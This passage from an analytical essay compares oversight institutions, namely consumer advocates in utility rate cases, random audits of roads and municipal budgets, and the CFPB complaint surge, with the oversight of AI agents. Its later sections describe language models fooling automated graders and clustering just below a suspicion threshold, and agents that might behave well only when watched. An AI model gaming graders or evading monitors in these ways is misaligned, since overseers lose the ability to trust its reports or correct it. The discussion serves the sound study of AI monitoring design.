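Green doubts that better-designed oversight duties would solve the problem. He surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that prescribed some form of human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, and that requiring it causes harm by making flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, blame tends to fall on the front-line employee who approved the decision rather than on the officials who bought the system.

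Suppose an algorithm would make 100 harmful errors a year, and a reviewer would catch 14 of them. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, adding the reviewer prevents 14 errors. But if the agency adopted the algorithm only because a reviewer would check it, adding the reviewer leads to 86 algorithmic errors that would not otherwise have happened. Whether that makes things worse overall depends on how many errors the old procedure made.

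Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that a score can improve decisions only by influencing them, so a score that may only support a decision the judge would have reached anyway has no purpose.

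The evidence he gathers is mostly discouraging. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and they tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. But staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Most of this research concerns people who received a prediction about someone else. A developer supervising a coding agent can often run the code and see whether it works, so the findings may be too pessimistic for that setting.

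The objection applies less to Article 14 than to some of the policies Green surveyed, because the AI Act does not treat a human reviewer as enough to make a system acceptable. Oversight is meant to deal especially with risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements. But the article does not require evidence that the oversight works, and an organisation could still point to its reviewers when critics question the system.

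Green would still allow human review, but he would require a government agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any proposed human oversight is effective. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm. For an AI agent, a trial with planted errors could supply some of the evidence that oversight works.

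Public review also has a weakness, because it would create another docket, which the company selling the algorithm would probably follow more closely than the people whose cases it decides would.

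## Utility rate cases and the publicly funded consumer advocate

Customers have long been absent from electricity rate cases, the same weakness that threatens Green's proposal, so most American states now pay a public office to represent them there.

### How a rate case works

An electric utility usually has a monopoly on delivering power in its area, so a state commission sets its prices. A utility that wants to charge more starts a rate case. Its filing can run to thousands of pages, written by lawyers, accountants and engineers who do this work year after year. After hearings, the commissioners decide how much revenue the utility may collect and how to divide the bill between households and businesses. The basic formula is

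revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the money invested in power lines and other equipment, counting only the spending that the commission considers prudent. Lenders supply some of that money and shareholders supply the rest. The profit allowed on the shareholders' part, called the return on equity, is often fiercely disputed.

A small change in this return matters far more to the utility than to any one customer. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, calculated that 0.45 percentage points of return was worth $7.9 million a year to an average utility in 2007 and cost the average household $6.12 a year.

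A utility can also return for another rate review. Between 1980 and 2007, the average electric utility had one every 3.6 years, and utilities started the vast majority of them. According to *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026), utilities time their requests to their advantage. Allowed returns rise soon after the cost of raising capital goes up, but respond more slowly when it falls. A utility that is happy with its current return can choose not to ask for a review.

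Commissions rarely grant utilities everything they request. Over the past five years they approved 64 per cent of the dollar value requested, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report described in *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher* (Martucci, 2026). That percentage does not measure how well commissions scrutinised the requests, because a utility can ask for more than it expects to get. In North Carolina, Duke Energy cut its proposed household increase from 18 to 11.6 per cent after pushback, but commissioners were still uneasy about it (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke reduces rate hike request, still faces regulator pushback*).

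### A public office that argues for consumers

Most consumer advocates date from the 1970s and 1980s, when fuel costs rose steeply. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) reports that by 1980 electric utilities were requesting about $11 billion in rate increases, more than ten times the 1970 figure. Before the advocates existed, a commission could refuse to let a consumer group take part in a case, and the group might spend much of its money just arguing for a hearing. Today more than 40 states have an advocate, according to the energy research organisation RMI.

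An advocate has an automatic right to take part in rate cases, though it has no vote on the commission. It receives the evidence the utility files, calls its own expert witnesses and can appeal to the state courts. The commission must base its decision on the evidence and explain why it preferred one position to another. If the commission ignores the advocate's witnesses, a court may overturn the decision.

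In 2006 the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return on equity of 11 per cent. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission allowed 10.045 per cent, slightly less than the 10.19 per cent its own staff had recommended.

In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. In a state with two million customers, a $2 million office would cost each of them a dollar a year. The money may come from the state budget or a fee on utility bills, and some non-profit advocates rely on dues or donations, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy (2022). Because taxes and fees are compulsory, they avoid Olson's free-rider problem. According to a Montana Legislature budget document, the state charges regulated companies just enough to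 cover the advocate's budget and reduces the next year's fee if it collects too much.

California has a public office too, but outside groups can also be paid for taking part. A group that could not otherwise afford to participate can claim its reasonable costs if the commission finds that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The utility pays the group and recovers the money from customers. This rewards useful evidence and lets several groups compete to supply it. But the group has to pay its lawyers and experts first. If it spends $100,000 and has a 70 per cent chance of recovering it all, and otherwise gets nothing, it loses $30,000 on average. It also has a reason to avoid arguments that the commission is unlikely to accept, even if they are right.

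### What changed in states with advocates

Fremeth and colleagues examined all 1,349 major rate reviews of American electric utilities completed between 1980 and 2007. They compared states with and without an advocate and allowed for permanent differences between states, so the estimates for returns and reviews depend largely on what changed in the 17 states that created an advocate from 1980 onwards.

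| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of an advocate | Saving per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rate review in a given year | 28% | −14 points | Not estimated |
| Allowed return on equity | 13.5% | −0.45 points | $6.12 a year |
| Household price divided by the price for other customers | 1.38 | −0.12 | $42 a year |

The reduction in returns lowered an average utility's operating income by 3.7 per cent. Households apparently gained much more from a shift of costs onto businesses. But that estimate is fragile, as Fremeth and colleagues acknowledge, because the price data began in 1990 and only three states created an advocate after that.

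They think rate reviews fell because utilities put off requests they expected an advocate to oppose, and perhaps controlled their costs more tightly. If so, the cases that still went ahead were the ones the utility expected to do well in. Without a correction for this, the estimated effect on returns was only 0.33 points. Fewer reviews are not always good for customers, because interest rates fell for most of the period and a utility that avoided a review could keep a return set when capital was more expensive.

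### States choose whether to have an advocate

A state that creates an advocate may also be changing in other ways that lower returns. Holburn and Vanden Bergh studied 46 states from 1970 to 1995, 31 of which created an advocate. Governments in which Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers were about four times as likely as others to create one. Those least sure of re-election had an estimated 20 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, and those most sure had less than 1 per cent. Their explanation is that a government expecting to lose power wanted to protect its policy from its successors, while a secure one could supervise the commission itself.

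The legislature's politics could bias the estimated effect of a consumer advocate in either direction. A legislature that favours consumers may also press the commission to cut returns, so the advocate would get credit for the legislature's work. If the majority then loses office, a less sympathetic successor may allow higher returns, which would hide part of the advocate's effect.

Fremeth and colleagues tried to solve the problem with an instrumental variable, something that makes an advocate more likely but has no other connection to returns. They used whether a state had an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government. The estimated effect rose to 0.83 points, and they concluded that the main estimate might be too low. But they chose ombudsmen because states that have them may favour consumers more generally. If so, the instrument reflects the same political attitudes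 it is supposed to rule out.

Timing also makes the effect hard to isolate, because 13 of the 17 states created their advocates by 1984, shortly before allowed returns began a long nationwide decline. The study adjusts for interest rates, but other changes across the country could still be mistaken for the effect of new advocates. A 2002 analysis by Holburn and Spiller, which covered only the 1980s, found a smaller effect of 0.19 to 0.37 points. Advocates probably lowered returns, but by an uncertain and fairly small amount.

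Allowed returns also remain high. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that these returns exceed several benchmarks for the cost of capital, and that consumers pay an average of $7 billion a year extra as a result. ILSR, a group that campaigns against utility monopolies, cites an estimate of up to $50 billion. The estimates differ partly because nobody can directly observe the return that shareholders require.

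### What happened in Georgia

Georgia stopped funding its consumer advocate's office in 2008 and formally abolished it in 2010. New York ended its Consumer Protection Board, which once had more than 40 staff, in 2011, according to a WAMC commentary, *New Yorkers need a utility advocate in their corner* (2025). Yet Fremeth and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no state that had dismantled its advocate.

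Inside Climate News' *Georgia Hasn't Had a Consumer Advocate for Electric Ratepayers for 18 Years* reports that utility cases in Georgia that once took six months can now take a day, because the commission's staff and the utility settle before anyone presents evidence. The commission took one day to approve a settlement that passed $7.56 billion of nuclear construction costs on to customers. Environmental groups may testify, but they cannot join settlement talks and often lack the right to demand documents. Between 2010 and 2024, electricity prices rose about 50 per cent for households and 15 per cent for industry. One would expect this pattern after a state loses its consumer advocate, but evidence from one state, with no comparison, cannot show that the loss caused it.

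Restoring the office would cost about $1 million a year, compared with about $7.5 billion for the nuclear settlement. Tom Bond, the commission's director of utilities, argued that Georgia did not need the office because some of the commission's staff already represent the public interest and voters elect the commissioners. "There is no intermediary between them and their constituents," Bond told legislators (The Current, 2024). At the time, a lawsuit had put the commissioners' elections on hold.

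Bond's argument about elections has some support. Fremeth and colleagues found that elected commissions allowed lower returns, although the result depends on the states that changed how they chose commissioners. The argument about staff is weaker, because staff work for the commissioners who decide the case. The commission has often given Georgia Power more than staff recommended, and staff cannot appeal against their employer. A bill to restore the advocate failed again in March 2026, although two newly elected commissioners supported it.

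### Low prices, private deals and dependent advocates

An advocate that wins lower prices now may leave future customers with worse equipment. Scott Aaronson, a former secretary of an electricity industry council, argues in *Don’t gut the utility model just as we need it most* (2026) that cutting returns would make the grid more fragile without lowering bills. Returns do appear to affect investment, as Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that one extra percentage point of return goes with 2 to 4 per cent more capital. The extra capital could make the grid sturdier or be unnecessary, and Fremeth and colleagues did not measure reliability. Nobody represents future customers at the hearing, and the politicians who appoint most advocates face voters who pay today's bills.

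Advocates also negotiate privately with utilities. A settlement saves time and can win concessions, but outsiders cannot see what the advocate gave up. Consumers' interests can also conflict, since a lower price for households can mean a higher one for factories. Sixteen of the 31 advocates in Holburn and Vanden Bergh's study represented industrial customers as well as households. In Ontario, which had no public advocate, large industrial and commercial organisations dominated consumer representation, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario’s Energy Sector* (2016).

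Politicians can weaken an advocate by cutting its budget. Robert Baker, a former Georgia commissioner, says utilities regularly lobbied for such cuts while Georgia's advocate office existed. Montana funds its advocate through a fee, but the fee only covers the budget the legislature approves.

Advocates' work is also spreading beyond rate cases. Katz and Schneider (2023) describe advocates who must attend working groups, task forces and legislative hearings. E&E News reports in *Data center boom raises stakes for consumer advocates* that federal regulators and regional grid operators make other costly decisions, which offices with small budgets struggle to follow. A utility with more staff can attend more of these meetings, much as industry did before the EPA proposed its air-toxics rules.

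Demand for scrutiny is growing. Utilities requested $4.5 billion in rate increases in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier (Walton 2026, *US electric, gas utility rate requests spike to $4.5B in Q3*). Maryland's advocate is seeking a lower return for the utility Pepco in a closely watched case (Trabish 2026, *Utility profits in the crosshairs amid affordability concerns*). After the November elections, the president of the national association of utility commissioners said that new leaders and customers were "questioning our foundational regulatory approaches" (Howland 2026, *Inside the 'pressure cooker'*). Public anger may produce larger budgets for advocates, but offices that depend on it could lose that money when prices stop rising.

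### A third party with full standing

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a general case for adding a party like the consumer advocate in *Tripartism* (1991). A regulator that deals repeatedly with the same firm can build trust and find cheaper ways to meet the law's aims, but that closeness also makes capture easier. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion reduces this risk but makes cooperation harder.

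The 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* illustrates the problem with an example from the political scientist John Scholz. Each cell in the example's table shows how much sulphur pollution the rules prevent in a year and what the firm pays.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm cooperates** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

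If the regulator is always flexible, the firm saves $1 million by evading. If the regulator is flexible only with firms that cooperate, evading costs the firm $3 million and cooperating costs it $2 million, so the firm does better to cooperate. A captured regulator may never carry out its threat to become strict, so Ayres and Braithwaite would let a public-interest group carry it out instead.

The group would have the right to see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations, and sue or prosecute as the regulator can. In workplace safety, for example, a union representative could accompany the inspector and take a case to court if the inspector did not. Utility advocates can see much of the regulator's information, negotiate, and appeal, but they generally cannot take over the commission's enforcement powers. The research on rate cases therefore tests only part of the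 proposal. Ayres and Braithwaite also designed it mainly for enforcing existing rules, whereas a rate case sets new prices.

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a firm might capture the group too, so they proposed letting rival groups see the deals and compete for the seat. California's payments to outside groups come closer to this than a single state office does. Competition requires groups that can afford to take part, and Ayres and Braithwaite said the idea would not work if the weaker party lacked power and information. They wanted the state to pay for experts. They called their case "purely theoretical", and a critical review, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objected that they underestimated the subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

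### An opponent for AI agents

An organisation that relies on AI agents could appoint someone whose only job is to argue against what the agents propose. That person would need the agents' full logs. With only the agents' summaries, they would be in a similar position to the groups in Georgia that cannot demand documents and have to rely heavily on the utility's account of its own costs.

The opponent's budget would have to grow with the agents' activity. The organisation could charge each team a percentage of what it spends on running agents, a variation on Montana's fee. Someone outside those teams should set the percentage and appoint the opponent, so that a team could not cut the budget after an inconvenient objection.

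A right to appeal afterwards is often enough in a rate case, because the commission can correct a price later. When an agent's action is irreversible, the opponent would need the power to halt it until someone had heard the objection. Whoever hears the objection, like the separate reviewer that Mitchell and colleagues propose, should not benefit from approving the action. That person should have to answer in writing, because a consumer advocate's influence depends heavily on the commission's duty to give reasons.

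A human opponent could not contest thousands of an AI agent's actions a day. New Hampshire's consumer advocate puts most of its limited resources into cases that set a precedent or would be especially costly for customers. An agent's opponent could likewise focus on standing permissions, large payments and irreversible changes.

Someone paid to object may object too often, and each halt delays useful work. The organisation could pay a bonus for objections upheld on appeal, but as in California, this would discourage difficult or unfamiliar arguments. A salaried opponent with a fixed number of halts each month would have to choose carefully, though an agent might propose something dangerous after the halts ran out. The organisation could exempt irreversible actions from the limit.

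Such an opponent would not be worth its cost for one person using a coding agent on a private project. The case for one is stronger when an agent's mistakes would harm many outsiders, such as customers or benefit claimants, who each lose too little to investigate and have no right to see the logs.

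## Random audits of roads and town budgets

A human opponent with a limited budget could examine only a fraction of what a busy AI agent does. Governments have much the same problem when they send money to thousands of villages and towns. Some respond by auditing a few of those places at random, which is a form of police-patrol oversight. An audit can detect past theft, and the prospect of one can deter theft even in places the auditors never visit.

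### When a penalty deters

The threat of a penalty deters someone who cares only about money when

*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from the offence. In Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the example is a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which deters like a certain fine of $100. Now suppose a road builder can pocket $400 by leaving out some gravel, and the penalty is $5,000. If the chance of punishment is 4 per cent, the expected penalty is $200 and theft pays. At 10 per cent it is $500, and theft does not pay.

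Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, show that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence, just as acquitting the guilty does. Suppose auditors visit 10 per cent of builders and the fine for stealing is $5,000. If the auditors clear 20 per cent of the guilty builders they visit and wrongly fine 10 per cent of the honest ones, the expected penalty is $400 for stealing and $50 for honesty. Stealing then adds only $350 to a builder's expected penalty, compared with $500 if auditors made no mistakes, so thefts worth between $350 and $500 become profitable.

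The odds that matter are the ones the builder believes, which may differ from the true ones.

The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that halving the number of audits and doubling the fine leaves *p* × *F* unchanged and saves money on auditors. But nobody can pay more than they own, and very harsh penalties for small offences remove the reason to stop at small ones. Stigler gave the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000.

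### Digging up roads in Java

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) reported an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for the work, more than its usual annual budget. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

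Olken measured theft by comparing each village's reported spending on its road with an independent estimate of the road's cost. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along the finished road and measured the layers of material. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand and gravel is lost on any building site even without theft, so Olken's team also built four short test roads from known quantities of material and measured how much they could find afterwards.

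About 27.7 per cent of spending was missing in the villages without a promised audit and 19.2 per cent in those with one, a fall of 8.5 percentage points, or nearly a third. The estimate is imprecise, and in one version of the analysis the fall was only 4.8 points. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other works built alongside the roads, the fall was about 9 points in every version.

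The fall came from deterrence. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, because the auditors rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution and *p* therefore remained low. They found fault with 90 per cent of villages, but mostly over paperwork, such as a missing receipt or a tender that nobody had put in writing. The more likely penalties were public embarrassment and losing the next election. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimated that the audits brought missing spending down to about 6 per cent.

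The auditors did not check who got jobs on the project. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely. The average for all households was 30 per cent. Officials may have replaced one way of profiting with another, but they may also have wanted workers they could trust. Olken treats the evidence for favouritism as suggestive.

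The audits cost $335 per village and reduced missing spending by $468. The experiment raised the chance of an audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent, so it provides little evidence about the effect of chances in between. Olken thought that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the benefit.

### Inviting the villagers to watch

Olken also tried to get the villagers to supervise the work. Project officials already had to explain their spending at three public meetings, but the people who came were mostly the village elite. In some villages, Olken's team sent 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting, and in others it added an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

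Olson's theory explains part of this. The invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials. A worker who exposed stolen wages might get their own money back, whereas a thicker layer of gravel benefited everyone who used the road. Comment forms reduced missing spending by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points when schools handed them out, but had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to people who liked the project.

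*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a reanalysis with the same main title as the original paper, found that invitations and comment forms substantially reduced missing spending in villages without a promised audit. The effect disappeared in villages that were also promised an audit. If that is right, villagers may have left the monitoring to the auditors. I would want a new experiment to test this, because the original was not designed around this comparison. But an organisation that announces audits of its AI agents should at least check whether the agents' users stop paying attention.

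### Brazil's audit lottery

A Brazilian audit programme is closer to occasional oversight. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) describes how the federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities to audit in 2003 through public draws held alongside the national lottery, usually 60 at a time. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks in each municipality, inspecting a random selection of projects that had received federal money in the previous three or four years. The comptroller published the reports and sent them to prosecutors and the police.

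A municipality's chance of selection averaged 1.3 per cent per draw. Over a mayor's four-year term, it ranged from 8.6 per cent in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4 per cent in Rio de Janeiro.

Nobody knows how much corruption there was in places the auditors did not visit, so Avis and colleagues compared municipalities facing their first audit with others that had been audited before, after an earlier lottery picked them. Auditors found about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited places. Mismanagement, such as badly completed forms, was not measurably different between the two groups.

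The 8 per cent is the effect of having already been audited, not of the lottery itself, because both groups were in the lottery. If mayors had known the odds, an earlier audit should have made little difference. But the number of draws varied from one to seven a year with the federal budget, so mayors had to guess the odds, and an audit probably convinced them that the risk was real.

The effect on neighbours supports this explanation. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by about 7.5 per cent in municipalities with a local AM radio station and 10.4 per cent in those with local television. There was no sign of an effect in municipalities without local media. Audits may therefore deter much less corruption when nobody hears about them.

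Avis and colleagues also summarise two other studies. In 2009 the Brazilian comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. So a risk well short of certainty can change behaviour if people know about it. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could better anticipate the audits, reports published just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement faded in later rounds.

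### Prosecutors or voters?

A corrupt Brazilian mayor may lose an election or end up in court, and Avis and colleagues conclude that the courts mattered more. An audit raised the chance of a later police operation or a mayor's conviction by about 20 per cent, mainly in places that had a court district. Second-term mayors, who could not stand again, did not respond measurably less than first-term mayors, so fear of the voters cannot easily explain the whole effect. But these comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

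To separate the causes, the researchers fitted a mathematical model of mayors and voters to the data. In the model, legal discipline accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption and electoral discipline for 28 per cent. Less than 1 per cent comes from voters replacing corrupt mayors with better ones. The split depends on the model's assumptions, and the "legal" share could also include the effect of damage to a mayor's reputation. Still, the large legal share fits the Indonesian result, where auditors seldom produced evidence that could convict anyone and much of the theft continued.

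Mayors might also have learned to hide corruption better. Avis and colleagues could not rule this out, but they found no shift between types of fraud or towards spending where fraud is harder to detect. Auditors examined different sectors from one draw to the next, so mayors could not easily predict which sectors would go unaudited. In Java, by contrast, officials could be fairly sure that nobody would check whether the workers on the list were their relatives.

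### One bad act or twenty

Detection follows different arithmetic from deterrence. Suppose a reviewer checks 5 per cent of an AI agent's actions at random and always recognises a bad one. A single bad act has a 5 per cent chance of being among those checked. If the agent commits twenty, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The same formula described the persistent patent applicant's advantage, but here repetition helps the overseer. The last column of the table assumes a reviewer who recognises only half of the bad acts they check.

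| Bad acts | Chance of catching at least one | If the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% |

Sampling therefore suits small harms that recur. If an agent overcharges 1,000 customers by a few cents each, a 5 per cent sample would include about 50 of the overcharges. A reviewer who recognizes every overcharge in the sample would, on average, first catch one at the twentieth. The nineteen missed before it are tolerable if each is small and the company can refund them. Because many copies of an agent may share the same fault, one discovery can lead to a correction for all of them.

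Random audits work poorly for a single irreversible act. If an agent deletes the only backup of a database, there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody checks the deletion, and a reviewer who does check it will find the loss too late to prevent it. Such actions need approval in advance, which means choosing them by risk rather than at random. Stigler noticed that the same formula gives a calculating criminal a reason to commit very few, very large offences.

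The calculation also assumes that the reviewer samples individual actions. If the reviewer instead reads 5 per cent of an agent's sessions in full, and all twenty bad acts happen in one session, the chance of finding any of them is only 5 per cent. A larger sample also does not help with errors that the reviewer never recognises.

### Whom a penalty can influence

Mayors fear prison, but an AI agent has no money to lose, and punishment may not deter it. A penalty therefore has to affect whatever shapes the agent's behaviour, which may be the company that deploys it or the process that trains it.

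The law on employers and employees is a close precedent for companies that use AI agents. Polinsky and Shavell explain that if an employee cannot pay a fine, it should fall on the employer, who then has a reason to supervise properly. They set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. Suppose an AI agent leaks customer records, causing $10 million of harm, and investigators would trace such a leak to the company only 5 per cent of the time. The fine would have to be $200 million, which could bankrupt the company long before it paid in full.

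The fine can be smaller if it penalises the risky arrangement instead of the eventual harm. If giving the agent unrestricted access to those records creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of the leak, the expected harm is $10,000. With a 5 per cent chance of inspection, a fine of $200,000 would be enough. An inspector could also find the arrangement before anything leaked. But somebody has to estimate the risk, which is difficult for a new technology.

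Penalties can also be applied during training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models using an automated grader that the models could fool. For a random share of answers, they replaced the grader's score with one from a better grader and subtracted a fine if the first score had been far too high. Becker's theory predicts that frequent small fines and rare large ones will deter equally if the expected fine is the same. In the experiment, frequent audits with small fines worked better. Raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 per cent, with the expected fine unchanged, increased the model's win rate in comparisons by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits.

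One possible reason is that people can be deterred by hearing on the radio that a neighbour has been arrested, while a model in training has to receive the penalty itself. At an audit rate of 2 per cent, that rarely happens. But frequent audits also gave the models more scores from the better grader, so some of the improvement may have come from better feedback rather than deterrence.

Training could teach a model to satisfy auditors without teaching it to behave well. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), working out what the grader wants is a reliable way for a model to score well under almost any system of rewards. Wang and colleagues saw a first sign of this problem when they audited only answers that a fixed rule marked as suspicious: slightly too many answers fell just below the rule's threshold. Random audits were as effective per audit and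 had no threshold to stay under. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining random checks with checks triggered by suspicious behaviour, so that agents cannot behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

An audit may have no effect on a deployed agent. The agent will keep behaving the same way unless someone retrains it, rewrites its instructions or gives it a record of the finding. The overseer can still narrow its permissions or switch it off. Polinsky and Shavell call the human equivalent, such as taking away a dangerous driver's licence, incapacitation. It works on parties that no penalty can deter.

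### Reading the logs afterwards

Olken's engineers had to dig because they could not trust the villages' accounts. An agent's operator can have software record every command, message and payment as it happens, so an auditor can examine any action months later. Collecting this evidence takes little effort, but understanding it may still take a lot. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, a 5 per cent sample contains 500, and reading them at two minutes each would take nearly 17 hours.

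Software can reduce how much people have to read. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes an AI auditor that examined logs closely only when a first check raised suspicion. In two simulated systems, it processed over 80 per cent less text and detected the same harmful actions. A person still has to judge whatever the software flags, and if the first check misses something, it may never get a closer reading. Having a person read a few randomly chosen unflagged logs would show how often that happens.

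A complete log may also look proper when it is false. In the Javanese accounts, the prices were almost exactly right, but the missing money was hidden by overstated quantities, which the engineers could check only by measuring the road. An auditor of an AI agent likewise needs some evidence from outside the log. If the log records a successful backup, the auditor should try restoring it, and if it records a delivery of 300 sacks of cement, someone should count them.

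## AI agents working for the diffuse side

Governments set up consumer advocates and random audits largely because people who each lose a little rarely act for themselves. AI agents may change that by reducing the work involved. If they reduce it for a lobby, they also reduce it for a household, which may gain more because the work previously kept it from acting at all. In Britain, a home's council tax band determines its local tax bill, and Computer Weekly put the cost of using AI to appeal against the band at "one click and about 12p".

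### The surge in complaints to the CFPB

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a US agency that takes complaints about banks, debt collectors and other financial companies. It sends most complaints to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond. People whose complaints succeed can get a refund or a corrected record.

| Year | Complaints received | Change from the year before |
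|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | |
| 2022 | 1,287,000 | +29% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | +29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | +92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | +108% |

The 2022 total comes from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2023) and the rest from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Complaints rose about fivefold between 2022 and 2025, but they had already more than tripled in the previous three years. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and complaints grew no faster in 2023 than in 2022. The steepest growth came later, as AI tools spread, so the timing neither proves nor rules out that AI contributed.

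The number of complaints is also higher than the number of people complaining, because one submission can produce complaints against up to four companies. In 2025, 88 per cent of complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting, mostly the files that lenders use to judge whether someone will repay a loan. That category accounts for about 90 per cent of the increase since 2019.

### Copied text and AI-written text

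In its 2026 report, the CFPB blames AI tools that "empower bad actors to flood the system", but does not estimate how many complaints AI wrote. A later CFPB statement lists AI as one of several causes, along with credit repair companies, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, and new businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information.

The complaints' wording suggests that copying was a bigger factor than individual AI drafting. *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on the financial fraud blog Frank on Fraud, used Anthropic's Claude to compare 3.8 million published narratives, which are people's own accounts of what happened. Of those published in 2025, 59.3 per cent matched another narrative word for word, up from 3.2 per cent in 2015. People who each ask a chatbot for help would rarely get identical text. The most common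 template has appeared 93,287 times since April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and about a third of the copies contain the same grammatical mistake. Sellers offered the template online as part of a package for $5 to $15.

The analysis covers only people who agreed to publish their narratives. A template's seller could have used AI to write it, and AI could also have written many of the 40 per cent of narratives that matched no other. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) used 687,241 narratives from January 2022 to August 2024 to study AI-assisted writing. Outsiders can no longer repeat such work on new complaints, because the CFPB announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing narratives (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*).

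AI probably added to the surge, but the public evidence does not show that ordinary people using AI caused most of it. Evidence from other public services has a similar weakness. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in demand to AI. In 87 per cent of them, the suspected mechanism was that a language model made legal or official-sounding text easy to write. Because they selected cases already attributed to AI, the collection cannot show how common such surges are or how much AI contributed to them.

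### More relief, but less per complaint

Companies responded on time to 99.6 per cent of the complaints the CFPB sent them in 2025, almost the same rate as in 2024. The CFPB could keep up because it forwarded the complaints, 97 per cent of them within a day, and companies did most of the work of handling them. The maintainers of curl, by contrast, had to investigate every report themselves.

A company may reply promptly and still refuse relief. In 2024, companies reported giving relief in more than half of credit-reporting complaints, according to the CFPB (2025). In 2025, they reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a credit file, in 40 per cent, and almost never paid money. For debt-collection complaints, non-monetary relief fell from 27 per cent in 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB publishes annual report on FDCPA findings from 2024* (2025), to 23 per cent in 2025.

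The number of people who got relief still rose. The three main credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025, an increase of about 60 per cent, while credit-reporting complaints more than doubled. The comparison is rough because the CFPB later found that companies had been using different definitions of relief. Some of the relief may also have been undeserved. If a bureau deletes the record of a genuine unpaid debt, the next lender may take a loss and pass it on to other borrowers.

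Companies reported paying complainants $104.8 million in 2025, a figure the CFPB did not verify. More than half went to people complaining about bank accounts. People complaining about credit reporting received $2.1 million, or about 36 cents per complaint, so few of the people behind the surge can have received much.

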